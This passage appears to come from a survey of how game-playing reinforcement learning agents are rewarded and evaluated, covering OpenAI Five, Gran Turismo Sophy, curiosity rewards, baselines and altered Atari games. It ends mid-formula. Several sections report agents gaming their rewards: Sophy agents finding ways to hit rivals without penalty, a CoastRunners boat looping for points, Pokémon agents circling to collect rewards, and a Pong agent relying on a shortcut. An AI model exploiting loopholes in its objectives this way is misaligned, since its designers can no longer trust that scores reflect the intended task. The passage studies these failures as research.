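Ending a training episode whenever the agent loses a life may well teach it something useful, and Toromanoff and colleagues object to the practice partly for that reason. They regard it as knowledge about particular games, which gives an agent an unfair advantage over others that have to discover the danger for themselves. They follow Machado and colleagues in ending training episodes only when the game is over. They changed other settings at the same time, including sticky actions, which repeat some of the agent's actions at random,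 so their results do not isolate the effect of changing when episodes end. The stricter rule can also leave an agent stuck for a long time, because many games require the player to press a particular button to continue after losing a life, and the agent may not have learned to do this.

### OpenAI Five: a reward with 21 weights

For complex games, researchers have often written a reward from scratch. OpenAI Five, the agent that Berner and colleagues describe, played Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five compete, and each player controls a character called a hero. A team wins by destroying the other side's main building, the ancient. Along the way, heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 heroes.

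An agent rewarded only for winning would have to work out which of about 20,000 decisions led to the result. The team therefore rewarded events that human players generally consider good. They chose the reward terms at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and later made only minor changes. The table shows some of the reward terms.

| Event | Reward | What the term assumes about good play |
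|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 to every hero on the team | Victory is the aim, though other events can earn as much |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 to every hero on the team | Taking this building goes a long way towards winning |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Wealth is useful even before the hero spends it |
| Dying | −1 | A hero should usually stay alive, but may accept death for a large enough gain |
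| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The gold and experience from a kill would otherwise make killing too attractive |
| Standing in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Heroes should keep to their assigned part of the map |

The reward function penalizes the agent for killing an enemy, but a kill also brings gold and experience, so the agent still gains from it overall. An auditor therefore has to add up all the terms that an event triggers, because the penalty alone suggests that the researchers disapproved of kills.

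Some of the relative rewards are surprising. Early in the game, a hero who gathers 833 units of gold earns as much reward as it would for winning. Spending seven seconds in the wrong lane brings a slightly larger penalty than dying. The reward for health follows a curve, with the lower half of a hero's health worth about two and a half times as much as the upper half, which encodes the view that a wound matters more to a hero who is already weak. Berner and colleagues say they set the curve once and never tuned it.

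Three further rules change these amounts:

- The researchers subtract the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, because whatever helps one team hurts the other. This also stops two copies of the agent from both profiting by prolonging a game.
- They multiply every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise dominate training. A barracks is worth 6 at the start but only about 0.6 after 45 minutes, so winning eventually outweighs everything else.
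- A setting called team spirit, written τ, determines how much heroes share. A hero's final reward is (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. If one hero earns 1 and the others nothing, that hero keeps 1 when τ is 0, and all five receive 0.2 when τ is 1.

The researchers ultimately cared about the whole team's success, but they started training with low team spirit (τ) so that each hero could first learn to fight from a selfish reward. They raised τ as training went on.

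In a small experiment, the researchers removed every reward term except winning and lengthened the horizon to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly and played the opening less well, but it still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program that OpenAI had written by hand and 254 for the version that beat the champions. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 percent of games. The agent therefore did not need the detailed reward to play competently, but the experiment was too small to show whether an agent could have reached championship level without it.

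Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but they acknowledge that the proof does not cover their version. They also think the reward probably influenced the agent's style. Early in training, the agent preferred large group fights to building up resources. However, they judged how well it played by whether it won, not by how much reward it earned.

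### Gran Turismo Sophy: putting a price on bad manners

Racing drivers have to win without causing collisions, which officials called stewards penalise. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, had to teach this etiquette to Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. They adjusted the weights on the reward's terms by hand and used slightly different terms for each track.

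| Term | How it works | What it assumes about good driving |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Pays for metres gained along the track, but nothing while off course | Distance counts only if the driver stays on the track |
| Off-course penalty | Grows with time off course and, on most tracks, with the square of speed | A fast shortcut is worse than a slow mistake |
| Wall penalty | Grows with contact time and the square of speed | Drivers should not use walls to slow down or turn |
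| Tyre-slip penalty | Applies when tyres slide away from the direction they point | A car is easier to control when its tyres grip |
| Passing bonus | Pays for ground gained on nearby cars and charges for ground lost | A race is a contest with other drivers as well as the clock |
| Any-collision penalty | Charges a fixed amount for contact, whoever caused it | A driver should avoid even collisions that are someone else's fault |
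| Rear-end penalty | Grows with the square of the difference in velocity | Hitting a car from behind at speed is especially bad |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Charges extra for contact that the agent probably caused | Some collisions deserve more blame than others |

The researchers added the passing bonus after finding that rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to race. It could follow a fast opponent at a safe distance and collect plenty of reward without risking a crash. The agent loses as much for being passed as it gains for passing, so it earns nothing by dropping back and overtaking again, whereas CoastRunners had no such protection against loops.

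Collisions were harder to score because the game records when two cars touch but not who is to blame, while stewards judge each incident in context. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to solve this. The team penalized early agents for every collision, and they drove too cautiously, braking or giving way when opponents came near. To show the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove alone.

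The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent had caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. In every version, the agents found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, test drivers warned that such driving would get the agents disqualified.

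The researchers solved this by giving the agent a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for clear offences. This is harsher than the sport's own rules, which don't punish a driver who is not at fault. The researchers accepted some unfairness to the agent to get a rule without loopholes. When they later removed collision penalties as an experiment, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them far too unsporting.

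Sophy's team lost the July event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70, and won a rematch in October by 104 to 52. By then, the penalty for any collision no longer made the agent timid, which Sony AI credits to better driving skill and better training opponents. Agents that trained against aggressive drivers with the same aim learned to keep away from other cars. An auditor who reads only the reward would miss this, because the same penalty affects behaviour differently depending on the agent's estimate of how likely a collision is.

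Sophy made 10 decisions a second with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9896, so a reward about 44 seconds away lost 99 percent of its value. A lap of the longest track took more than three minutes. The agent could hardly have learned from a reward at the finish line, so it received a steady reward for progress instead. That reward does little to encourage planning over a whole race, and strategy was Sophy's main weakness. For example, it would try hard to overtake a car that was about to serve a penalty, when a person might wait for that car to slow down. Discounting may have contributed, since it makes an early pass worth slightly more than a late one.

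### Rewards that language models write

Researchers can now hand part of this work to language models. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the data available from the newer game Gran Turismo 7 and a one-sentence goal, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

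The process has four rounds. In each, the language model writes ten reward functions in code, including the weights. A filter keeps the five that best match earlier judgements of driving, and the researchers train an agent with each one. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs using video and driving data, and picks the best. A person then watches that agent and writes comments, which the first model uses in the next round.

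The researchers repeated the process ten times. All ten final agents met their standard for clean driving, and three finished higher on average than Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten met the standard and one beat Sophy. The other seven failed mostly because they spent too long off the track or in contact with other cars. In this experiment, human comments did much to keep the reward close to the intended goal, though the models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may need less help.

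The standard for clean driving was a value judgement. The researchers trained five Sophy agents and set the limits at the worst collision time and the worst time off course among them. Any agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last. Sophy passed by definition, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. An agent got no credit for driving more cleanly than the limits required.

Ma and colleagues also examined 200 reward functions written by the model. Every function included terms for collisions, track limits and forward progress, and 91 percent penalised jerky driving. Only 15.5 percent gave a bonus for crossing the finish line, and 3.5 percent penalised overtaking while off the track. More than half rewarded staying near the centre of the track, on the assumption that this was the best path. That assumption is doubtful, since fast drivers normally use the full width of the road in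 a corner.

The language model's reward functions scored mostly the same kinds of event that Sophy's designers had chosen, and differed from one another mainly in their weights. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make almost any of these functions agree nearly perfectly with the best one on a sample of races. They then adjusted the weights of two functions that had performed poorly and retrained agents with them. Results improved with one function. With the other, agents gained places but had more collisions, so near-perfect agreement on sample races did not guarantee the same behaviour.

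*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) addresses how to choose weights. Its standard reward for Gran Turismo 7 is still a weighted sum of features, with different features for time trials and for races against opponents. But the researchers also learn weights from preferences between examples of driving. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with such preferences. It is 1 if the reward ranks every pair the same way, −1 if it reverses every pair, and 0 if it agrees on half of them. A reward that agrees on 75 of 100 pairs scores 0.5.

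With this method, nobody has to decide how many metres of progress should offset a collision, but someone still has to decide which of two drives is better, and people do not always agree. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare agents, and these people agreed with one another 79 percent of the time. The language model agreed with them 74 percent of the time. In the same study, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict reliably better than chance which agents would do well, but each run of the process collected at most 40.

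## Testing how much skill remains when the score is removed

A researcher can test how far an agent's success depends on the designer's points by training the agent without the score and using the score only to grade the result. If the agent still scores well, it did not need the points to learn how to play.

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, so the agent needs another one while the score is removed. The usual substitute is an intrinsic reward, which a program calculates from what the agent has seen and done, without any information about points.

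### Rewarding an agent for surprise

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran this test in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two mazes and two simulated robot tasks. Their reward was surprise. While the agent plays, a separate neural network learns to predict what will happen next, and the agent's reward is the size of the network's error:

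rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent sees at step t and aₜ is its action. The function φ condenses a screen into a short list of numbers, called features, and f is the network's prediction of the next screen's features. The agent gets little reward for familiar events because the network has learned to predict them, so it gets more by moving on to something new. Researchers call this reward curiosity, and they call an agent that learns from it a curious agent.

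The choice of features determines which surprises earn the agent reward. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Random features and inverse-dynamics features did better. Random features come from a network that keeps its random initial settings. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action led from one screen to the next, so they tend to capture things the agent can control.

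Curious agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70 percent. In a few games, including Breakout, they scored about as well as agents trained on the score. In others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they scored worse than random play. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

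### The end of play as a hidden reward

Burda and colleagues also removed the end-of-episode signal, which tells the learning algorithm that a playthrough is over and no more reward will follow. This signal can reveal a lot about the score. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and dies after T steps. With the signal, its discounted return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, surviving for 100 steps gives a discounted return of about 63, and 500 steps gives about 99, so the agent learns to stay alive. In Breakout, the player loses a life when the ball drops, and the ball breaks bricks for as long as it stays in play. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward for survival alone is therefore enough to get a high score. If the reward were −1 per step instead, the agent would try to die as soon as possible.

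Without the signal, the algorithm treats death as an ordinary step, after which the game restarts and rewards continue. A reward of 1 per step then adds up to 100 whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing from it. Curious agents still tended to avoid death, because it returned them to the start of the game, which the network could already predict well.

In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with survival as its only signal. Across 47 Atari games, it beat random play in 26 and reached human level in 8. Its median human-normalised score was 0.69%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Training on survival alone therefore achieves little in a typical game, but in a few games it is enough to match a person. When researchers describe an agent as trained without rewards, it is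 worth checking whether they also removed the survival signal.

### How low the bar is

Beating random play is a weak test of skill. An agent that had learned nothing would beat it by luck in about half of the 48 games. The better curious agents beat it in 36, too many to be explained by chance, but a win can be very narrow. Hansen and colleagues give a more demanding comparison on 47 games, using human-normalised scores.

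| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above random | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious, inverse-dynamics features | 8.5% | 24.5% | 34 | 5 |
| Curious, random features | 7.3% | 29.0% | 36 | 6 |
| Rewarded for survival | 0.7% | 57.7% | 26 | 8 |
| DQN trained on the score for 10 million steps | 9.9% | 28.1% | 41 | 7 |

Removing the score seems to reduce performance very little here. But researchers normally train DQN for much longer than 10 million steps, and agents trained on the score can perform much better. The single Pop-Art agent that learned all 57 Atari games reached a median of 110 percent. It used a later, stronger learning method, so the missing score explains only part of the gap.

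A fairer comparison keeps the learning algorithm the same. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) trained agents on the score, on an intrinsic reward, or on both. The two intrinsic rewards were prediction error with inverse-dynamics features and a novelty reward, which is high when a screen is unlike those the agent has seen before. The table shows average points per step over 100 million frames of training.

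| Training reward | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| Prediction error | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| Novelty | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Score | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| Score and prediction error | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
| Score and novelty | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, agents trained on either intrinsic reward did better than the agent trained on the score alone. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they did about as well as random play, while the score-trained agent earned five times as much. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that an agent trained on the score alone learned nothing useful, but the novelty reward helped agents find points. How much an agent's success depends on the points varies greatly between games, which an average over many games hides. These figures cover all of training, including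 the early stages when the agents played badly, so they understate how well each agent eventually played.

### Do designers reward curiosity?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works because good designers lay out a game as a curriculum, in which each challenge leads to a new one, so a player who looks for novelty also tends to earn points. In Breakout, each hit removes a brick and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times.

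This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Curiosity also discourages an agent from dying wherever death returns it to a familiar start, and an agent that lives longer usually has more time to score. That could produce much of the result even without a careful curriculum. A researcher could separate the two explanations by shuffling a game's levels so that they no longer build on one another, while keeping the scoring and the effect of death the same.

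In Pong, the score and the curiosity reward favour different behaviour. A player scores when the opponent misses the ball, which ends the rally. The curious agent's rallies kept getting longer while its score levelled off, and Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising bounces. When curiosity drove both paddles, the rallies became so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned and started cycling through background colours.

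An agent that can keep a rally going has learned much of what Pong requires, even if its score is modest. A high score from an agent trained without the score is good evidence that it can learn the game without the designer's points, but a low score is ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to play or may have had a reason to do something else.

### Telling a lack of skill from a different aim

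Showing the agent the score briefly at the end can resolve the ambiguity. Hansen and colleagues let an agent practise for 250 million steps without rewards, and it learned a range of clearly different behaviours. They then switched the score on for 100,000 steps, which the agent used only to estimate which behaviours earned points. Across 57 games, its median score rose from 3.8 to 9.0 percent of the human level, and the number of games at human level rose from 7 to 12. The agent had evidently acquired some skills that its earlier scores did not reflect, though it was still far behind people in most games.

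*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) separates exploring from scoring more completely. It compares 24 intrinsic rewards, each driving an agent to explore and build an internal model of its environment. A second policy then learns from the task's own rewards by practising inside that model, without influencing the exploration.

One environment was Craftax Classic, a survival game in which players gather resources and craft tools. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best method did 51 percent as well as an agent trained on the game's rewards. Rewarding simple prediction error worked particularly well. Many of the rewards for visiting rare states or producing recognisably different outcomes gave no benefit. On a set of 25 simulated movement tasks, by contrast, many methods matched the agent trained on the task.

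Matusch and colleagues graded agents by how much the screens they saw overlapped with those human players saw, rather than by points. In Seaquest, the agent trained only on the score had about half the overlap of random play, despite scoring far more points. Across all the games and agents, the variety of screens an agent saw correlated more strongly with this overlap (0.89) than its score did (0.67). But the set of human recordings was small, and the researchers did not know what instructions the players had received.

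### What people know before they start

People can often play a new game without a score, because the game's pictures suggest what to do. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a platform game in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not explain the goal.

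The researchers then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout, its reward or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects got misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
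| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Empty space was disguised, and platforms and ladders no longer looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid which objects were real | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues were hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The designer's drawings had conveyed the intended goal, and people understood it without earning any points. The hardest version was probably harder than its figures suggest, since many players gave up even though the researchers raised the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25.

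Dubey and colleagues also trained a curious agent, with an added reward for finishing, on a smaller game. It needed about 4 million actions, while people needed about 3,000. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this slowdown to the type of neural network they used. They averaged only runs in which the agent succeeded, so their results would not show any effect on how often it failed.

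Comparing an agent with a human player therefore partly measures how well the human recognizes what the designer's pictures represent. Recognizing them can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players walked straight to a princess and ended the game, while an agent acting at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much.

### A replacement reward has values of its own

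An agent trained without the score still learns from someone's judgement about what is worth doing. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game for the Game Boy, and at first rewarded it for seeing new screens. Whidden explains in an account for Dharna and colleagues that the program kept small copies of earlier screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen was not close to any of them.

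Rewarding new screens quickly got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept combining into screens that counted as new, which earned reward more easily than travelling to the next town. Whidden had wanted the agent to explore the world, but the reward measured changes in the picture. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

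Dharna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent that could detect the presence of flowers but not their exact shape would not have got stuck this way, though it might still have found another endless source of novelty.

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent cannot leave a television that shows random pictures. The mathematics of prediction error explains why. For each feature of the next screen, the average reward is

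(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

The first term shrinks as the network learns. The second is randomness that learning can't remove, so the agent would keep earning reward for watching even if the predictor were perfect.

Burda and colleagues did not notice this problem in their games, so they built a test for it. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent also earned a reward for reaching a goal at the far end. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

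*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent rewarded for novelty with one that pursues a specified goal. The novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long as the other in a room with a television that showed random pictures. Each picture counted as a separate state, so the novelty-seeking agent visited 91 percent of the possible states, compared with 36 percent for the other agent. A researcher who graded exploration by the number of states visited would have ranked the novelty-seeking agent first.

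One remedy is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for their error. The agent then earns nothing from random pictures in the long run, because the network never gets better at predicting them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests this in Atari games altered so that choosing to do nothing brings up a random photograph. Adding the photographs lowered the agent's performance by only 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down.

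Even when randomness is not a problem, designers must decide how much to reward novelty. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) gave their agent 2 points of reward for completing an event, such as an important battle, and 0.005 for each new location on the map, so one event was worth 400 new locations. They also rewarded the agent for healing its Pokémon and raising their levels.

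Without the reward for locations, the agent visited about 35 of them and reached none of the researchers' milestones. When the researchers made that reward ten times as large, the agent avoided battles and menus to save time for exploring. It beat the first gym leader, an early boss, in 4 percent of playthroughs, compared with 99 percent at the original rate. It also visited fewer locations, 3,284 against 4,275, probably because completing events extends the time limit and opens up more of the map. *PokeRL* (2026) reports related problems in the same game, where agents moved in loops to collect extra rewards or wandered around a small area.

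Curiosity has so far been less successful in long games of this kind than in Atari. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) let agents practise in Game Boy games without any game-specific reward, and concluded that curiosity alone cannot clear the games. Their curious agents often learned a single route to one very novel event, such as entering a new area. The researchers also write that curiosity can entirely replace game rewards in simpler environments like Atari, but this overstates the Atari results, where the median was about 8 percent of the human score.

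Ashok and colleagues used a curiosity reward to find surprising moments of play, and had a language model turn them into written guides. Reading the guides raised the model's task completion rate by 22 percent in some games but lowered it by 30 percent in the worst case. The curiosity reward could pick out unusual events, but the language model had to select the useful ones.

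## Testing the same agent against other baselines and altered games

Researchers can also keep an agent the same and change the human score they compare it with, the time they allow, or the game itself. If a small change turns an excellent result into a poor one, the original result depended on the test conditions as well as the agent's skill.

### The human-normalised score

Games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert each score to a percentage before they compare games:

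human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The three terms are the scores of the agent, of random play and of a chosen human. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score.

Suppose random play scores 100 points in some game, a human tester scores 1,100, the world record is 100,100, and an agent scores 3,100. After subtracting the random score from each, the same performance by the agent is 3,000 / 1,000 = 300% of the tester's score but 3,000 / 100,000 = 3% of the record.

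The choice of human baseline also changes how much each game counts in an average. In the next example, the record is 100 times as far above random play as the tester's score in game 1, and twice as far in game 2.

| Agent and baseline | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A against the tester | 300% | 50% | 175% |
| Agent B against the tester | 100% | 200% | 150% |
| Agent A against the record | 3% | 25% | 14% |
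| Agent B against the record | 1% | 100% | 50.5% |

Agent A has the higher mean when the tester is the baseline, but agent B does when the record is. A reader who sees only an average can't tell whether a different baseline would change the ranking.

### World records as the baseline

Most Atari papers compare agents with the human scores that DeepMind published with its DQN agent. Toromanoff and colleagues regard these as a beginner's scores. In 2019 they looked up the world records, which existed for 58 of the 61 games they studied, and placed them on the usual scale, where DeepMind's human score is 100%. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

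When the records became the new 100%, Rainbow's median score fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. In a typical game, Rainbow was much better than a beginner but nowhere near the best player, although a score of 200% had been easy to read as superhuman.

World records are a harsh standard for agents because a record is the best playthrough by someone who may have specialised in one game for years, while researchers usually report an agent's average over many playthroughs. A fairer test of whether an agent is superhuman might compare its average with an expert's average, or its best playthrough with the record.

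These figures describe the agents of 2019. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes later agents, including DeepMind's Agent57 from 2020, as superhuman in every Atari game. But Agent57 did this by passing the usual human benchmark, for which a score of 101% is enough, so the result does not show how many world records it could beat.

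### How long the agent may play

Researchers often stop an Atari playthrough after a fixed time. Machado and colleagues allowed 5 minutes, while the Rainbow paper allowed 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to playing time. The longer limit therefore multiplies its score by about six without any change in skill.

A time limit can also hide differences between agents. Toromanoff and colleagues note that three strong agents had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them survived until time ran out. They also consider a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong, since an agent could hardly earn that much in 30 minutes.

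They trained Rainbow again under stricter conditions and recorded its scores at three time limits. Here 100% is the world record.

| Time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Removing the limit barely changed the median but raised the mean by about two thirds, so the extra time mattered a lot in a few games. The mean would have risen further if the researchers had not capped scores at 200% of the record in games that an agent can play forever.

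Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no time limit, mainly because people needed several hours to set many of the records. In practice they stop a game at 100 hours, or after 5 minutes without any reward. They need the second rule because of software faults. BattleZone, for example, can freeze in a state where even 20 hours of random actions neither earn a point nor end play.

Both rules favour agents that can keep scoring for a long time. An agent in a scoring loop never goes 5 minutes without reward, so a boat like the one in CoastRunners could circle its lagoon for 100 hours, and its points lead over a boat that finished the race would keep growing.

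### Sticky actions

The software that researchers use to run Atari games is deterministic, meaning the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a long sequence of button presses, without responding to the screen.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to prevent this. Whenever the agent chooses an action, there is a fixed chance, usually 25 percent, that the game repeats the previous action instead. Suppose a memorised routine needs 20 changes of button, each at an exact moment. The chance that all 20 happen on time is

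0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

Machado and colleagues found that sticky actions, which make some button presses take effect late, greatly reduced the performance of an algorithm that exploited determinism but had little effect on DQN. Unlike an agent that replays a sequence of actions, one that responds to the screen can correct for a late press.

When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, its median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%. That drop is almost as large as the difference between Rainbow and the much older DQN under equal conditions. But they also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life and gave it all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones, so we can't tell from the drop how much Rainbow had relied on memorised sequences.

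Researchers disagree about whether agents should face this randomness during training. Go-Explore, an agent that did exceptionally well in Montezuma's Revenge, trained without it, and its developers argued for having some benchmarks that include randomness in training and some that don't. Sticky actions also make precise timing harder, which matters when comparing agents with human record holders, whose joysticks responded reliably.

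### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

An agent can pass the sticky actions test and still respond to the wrong thing on the screen. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents learn to use the opponent as a guide. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, a high-scoring agent could no longer catch the ball, even though the ball was still visible. Researchers call this shortcut learning, because the agent relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer.

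Importance maps, the usual way of inspecting an agent, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choices. In Pong, the map highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that understood the game. But the map shows only which objects matter, not how the agent uses them.

The agent's high score in Pong accurately reflected its wins, so the scoring rule was not at fault. But the score was poor evidence that the agent could track a ball, and only testing the agent on an altered version of the game could reveal this.

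### Changing one thing in a familiar game

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of tools for making such changes. The games' source code is not public, so the tools overwrite values in the console's memory while a game is running. Finding the right values to overwrite takes some investigation. For instance, Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in two places, and changing one of them has no effect.

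The researchers tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They also trained new agents on each altered game to check whether an agent could learn it. At least three people practised each original game and then played both versions. The table shows average scores.

| Game and alteration | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
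|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars have the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: player can punch with one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

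In Pong, the original agent went from winning easily to losing badly against an opponent that should be easier to beat. An agent trained on the altered game did very well, so the game was not too hard to learn. But people lost the altered game by about the same margin as the original agent, and they had lost the unaltered game by a similar margin. The original agent's drop in score shows what it relied on, but not that people play Pong better.

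The Kangaroo result has a different explanation. The player controls a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey at the top of the screen, and the game also gives points for collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removed an easy source of points. Even an agent trained on the altered game scored nothing, because it never got far enough to discover the reward for reaching the joey. The original agent had earned its 1,838 points from events the designer chose to reward along the way, and had not learned to complete the rescue. With the monkeys gone, people could climb straight to the joey, and their scores rose fivefold.

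People also did worse in one-armed Boxing, so the change may have made the game harder. A drop in an agent's performance is stronger evidence of a shortcut when people find the altered version no harder.

### Agents that fail at easier games

Blüml and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with more than 224 alterations across 33 games. They focused on simplifications, which they define as changes that do not make people perform worse. In one version of Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars are parked. In one version of Space Invaders, the player's shields are a few pixels further to the right, which people often don't notice.

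About 130 people each played one game in an online study. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test, then played an altered version for 15 minutes. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the alteration added police cars but raised the reward for robberies, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

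The researchers tested several kinds of agent on the same alterations without training them further. IMPALA scored best on the altered games but still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. The other agents that learned from pixels generally lost more.

The comparison gave people an advantage because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents had stopped learning. People also always played the altered game last, after up to half an hour of practice. Comparing them with a second group that continued with the original game would have shown how much of their improvement came from practice. The researchers chose these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail at simpler games in general. A broader test on about 30 alterations of 17 games still found significant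 losses for every type of agent.

IMPALA's average score fell by a large fraction on the altered games but stayed above the expert human level. Whether this counts as success depends on what a researcher wants to claim. IMPALA could still score many points in an unfamiliar version of a game, but it had not learned the game in a way that made simplified versions easier for it.

Agents given a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels coped better, with the best losing about 20 percent overall. Colour changes had little effect on them, but most changes to how the game worked still hurt them. This suggests that some shortcuts come from how an agent processes the picture, while others remain even when it is given the exact position of every object.

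In their provocative title, Blüml and colleagues use "intelligence" to mean only the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind. They tested agents that had each learned a single game. A language model that can play games it has never seen is a different kind of system, and researchers test it differently.

### ARC-AGI-3: scoring how quickly a player works out a new game

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, released 135 puzzle games. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed doesn't matter. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of recognisable objects such as keys, which removes most of the cues that Dubey and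 colleagues found helpful to human players.

Each game has several levels, which get harder. A completed level earns

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

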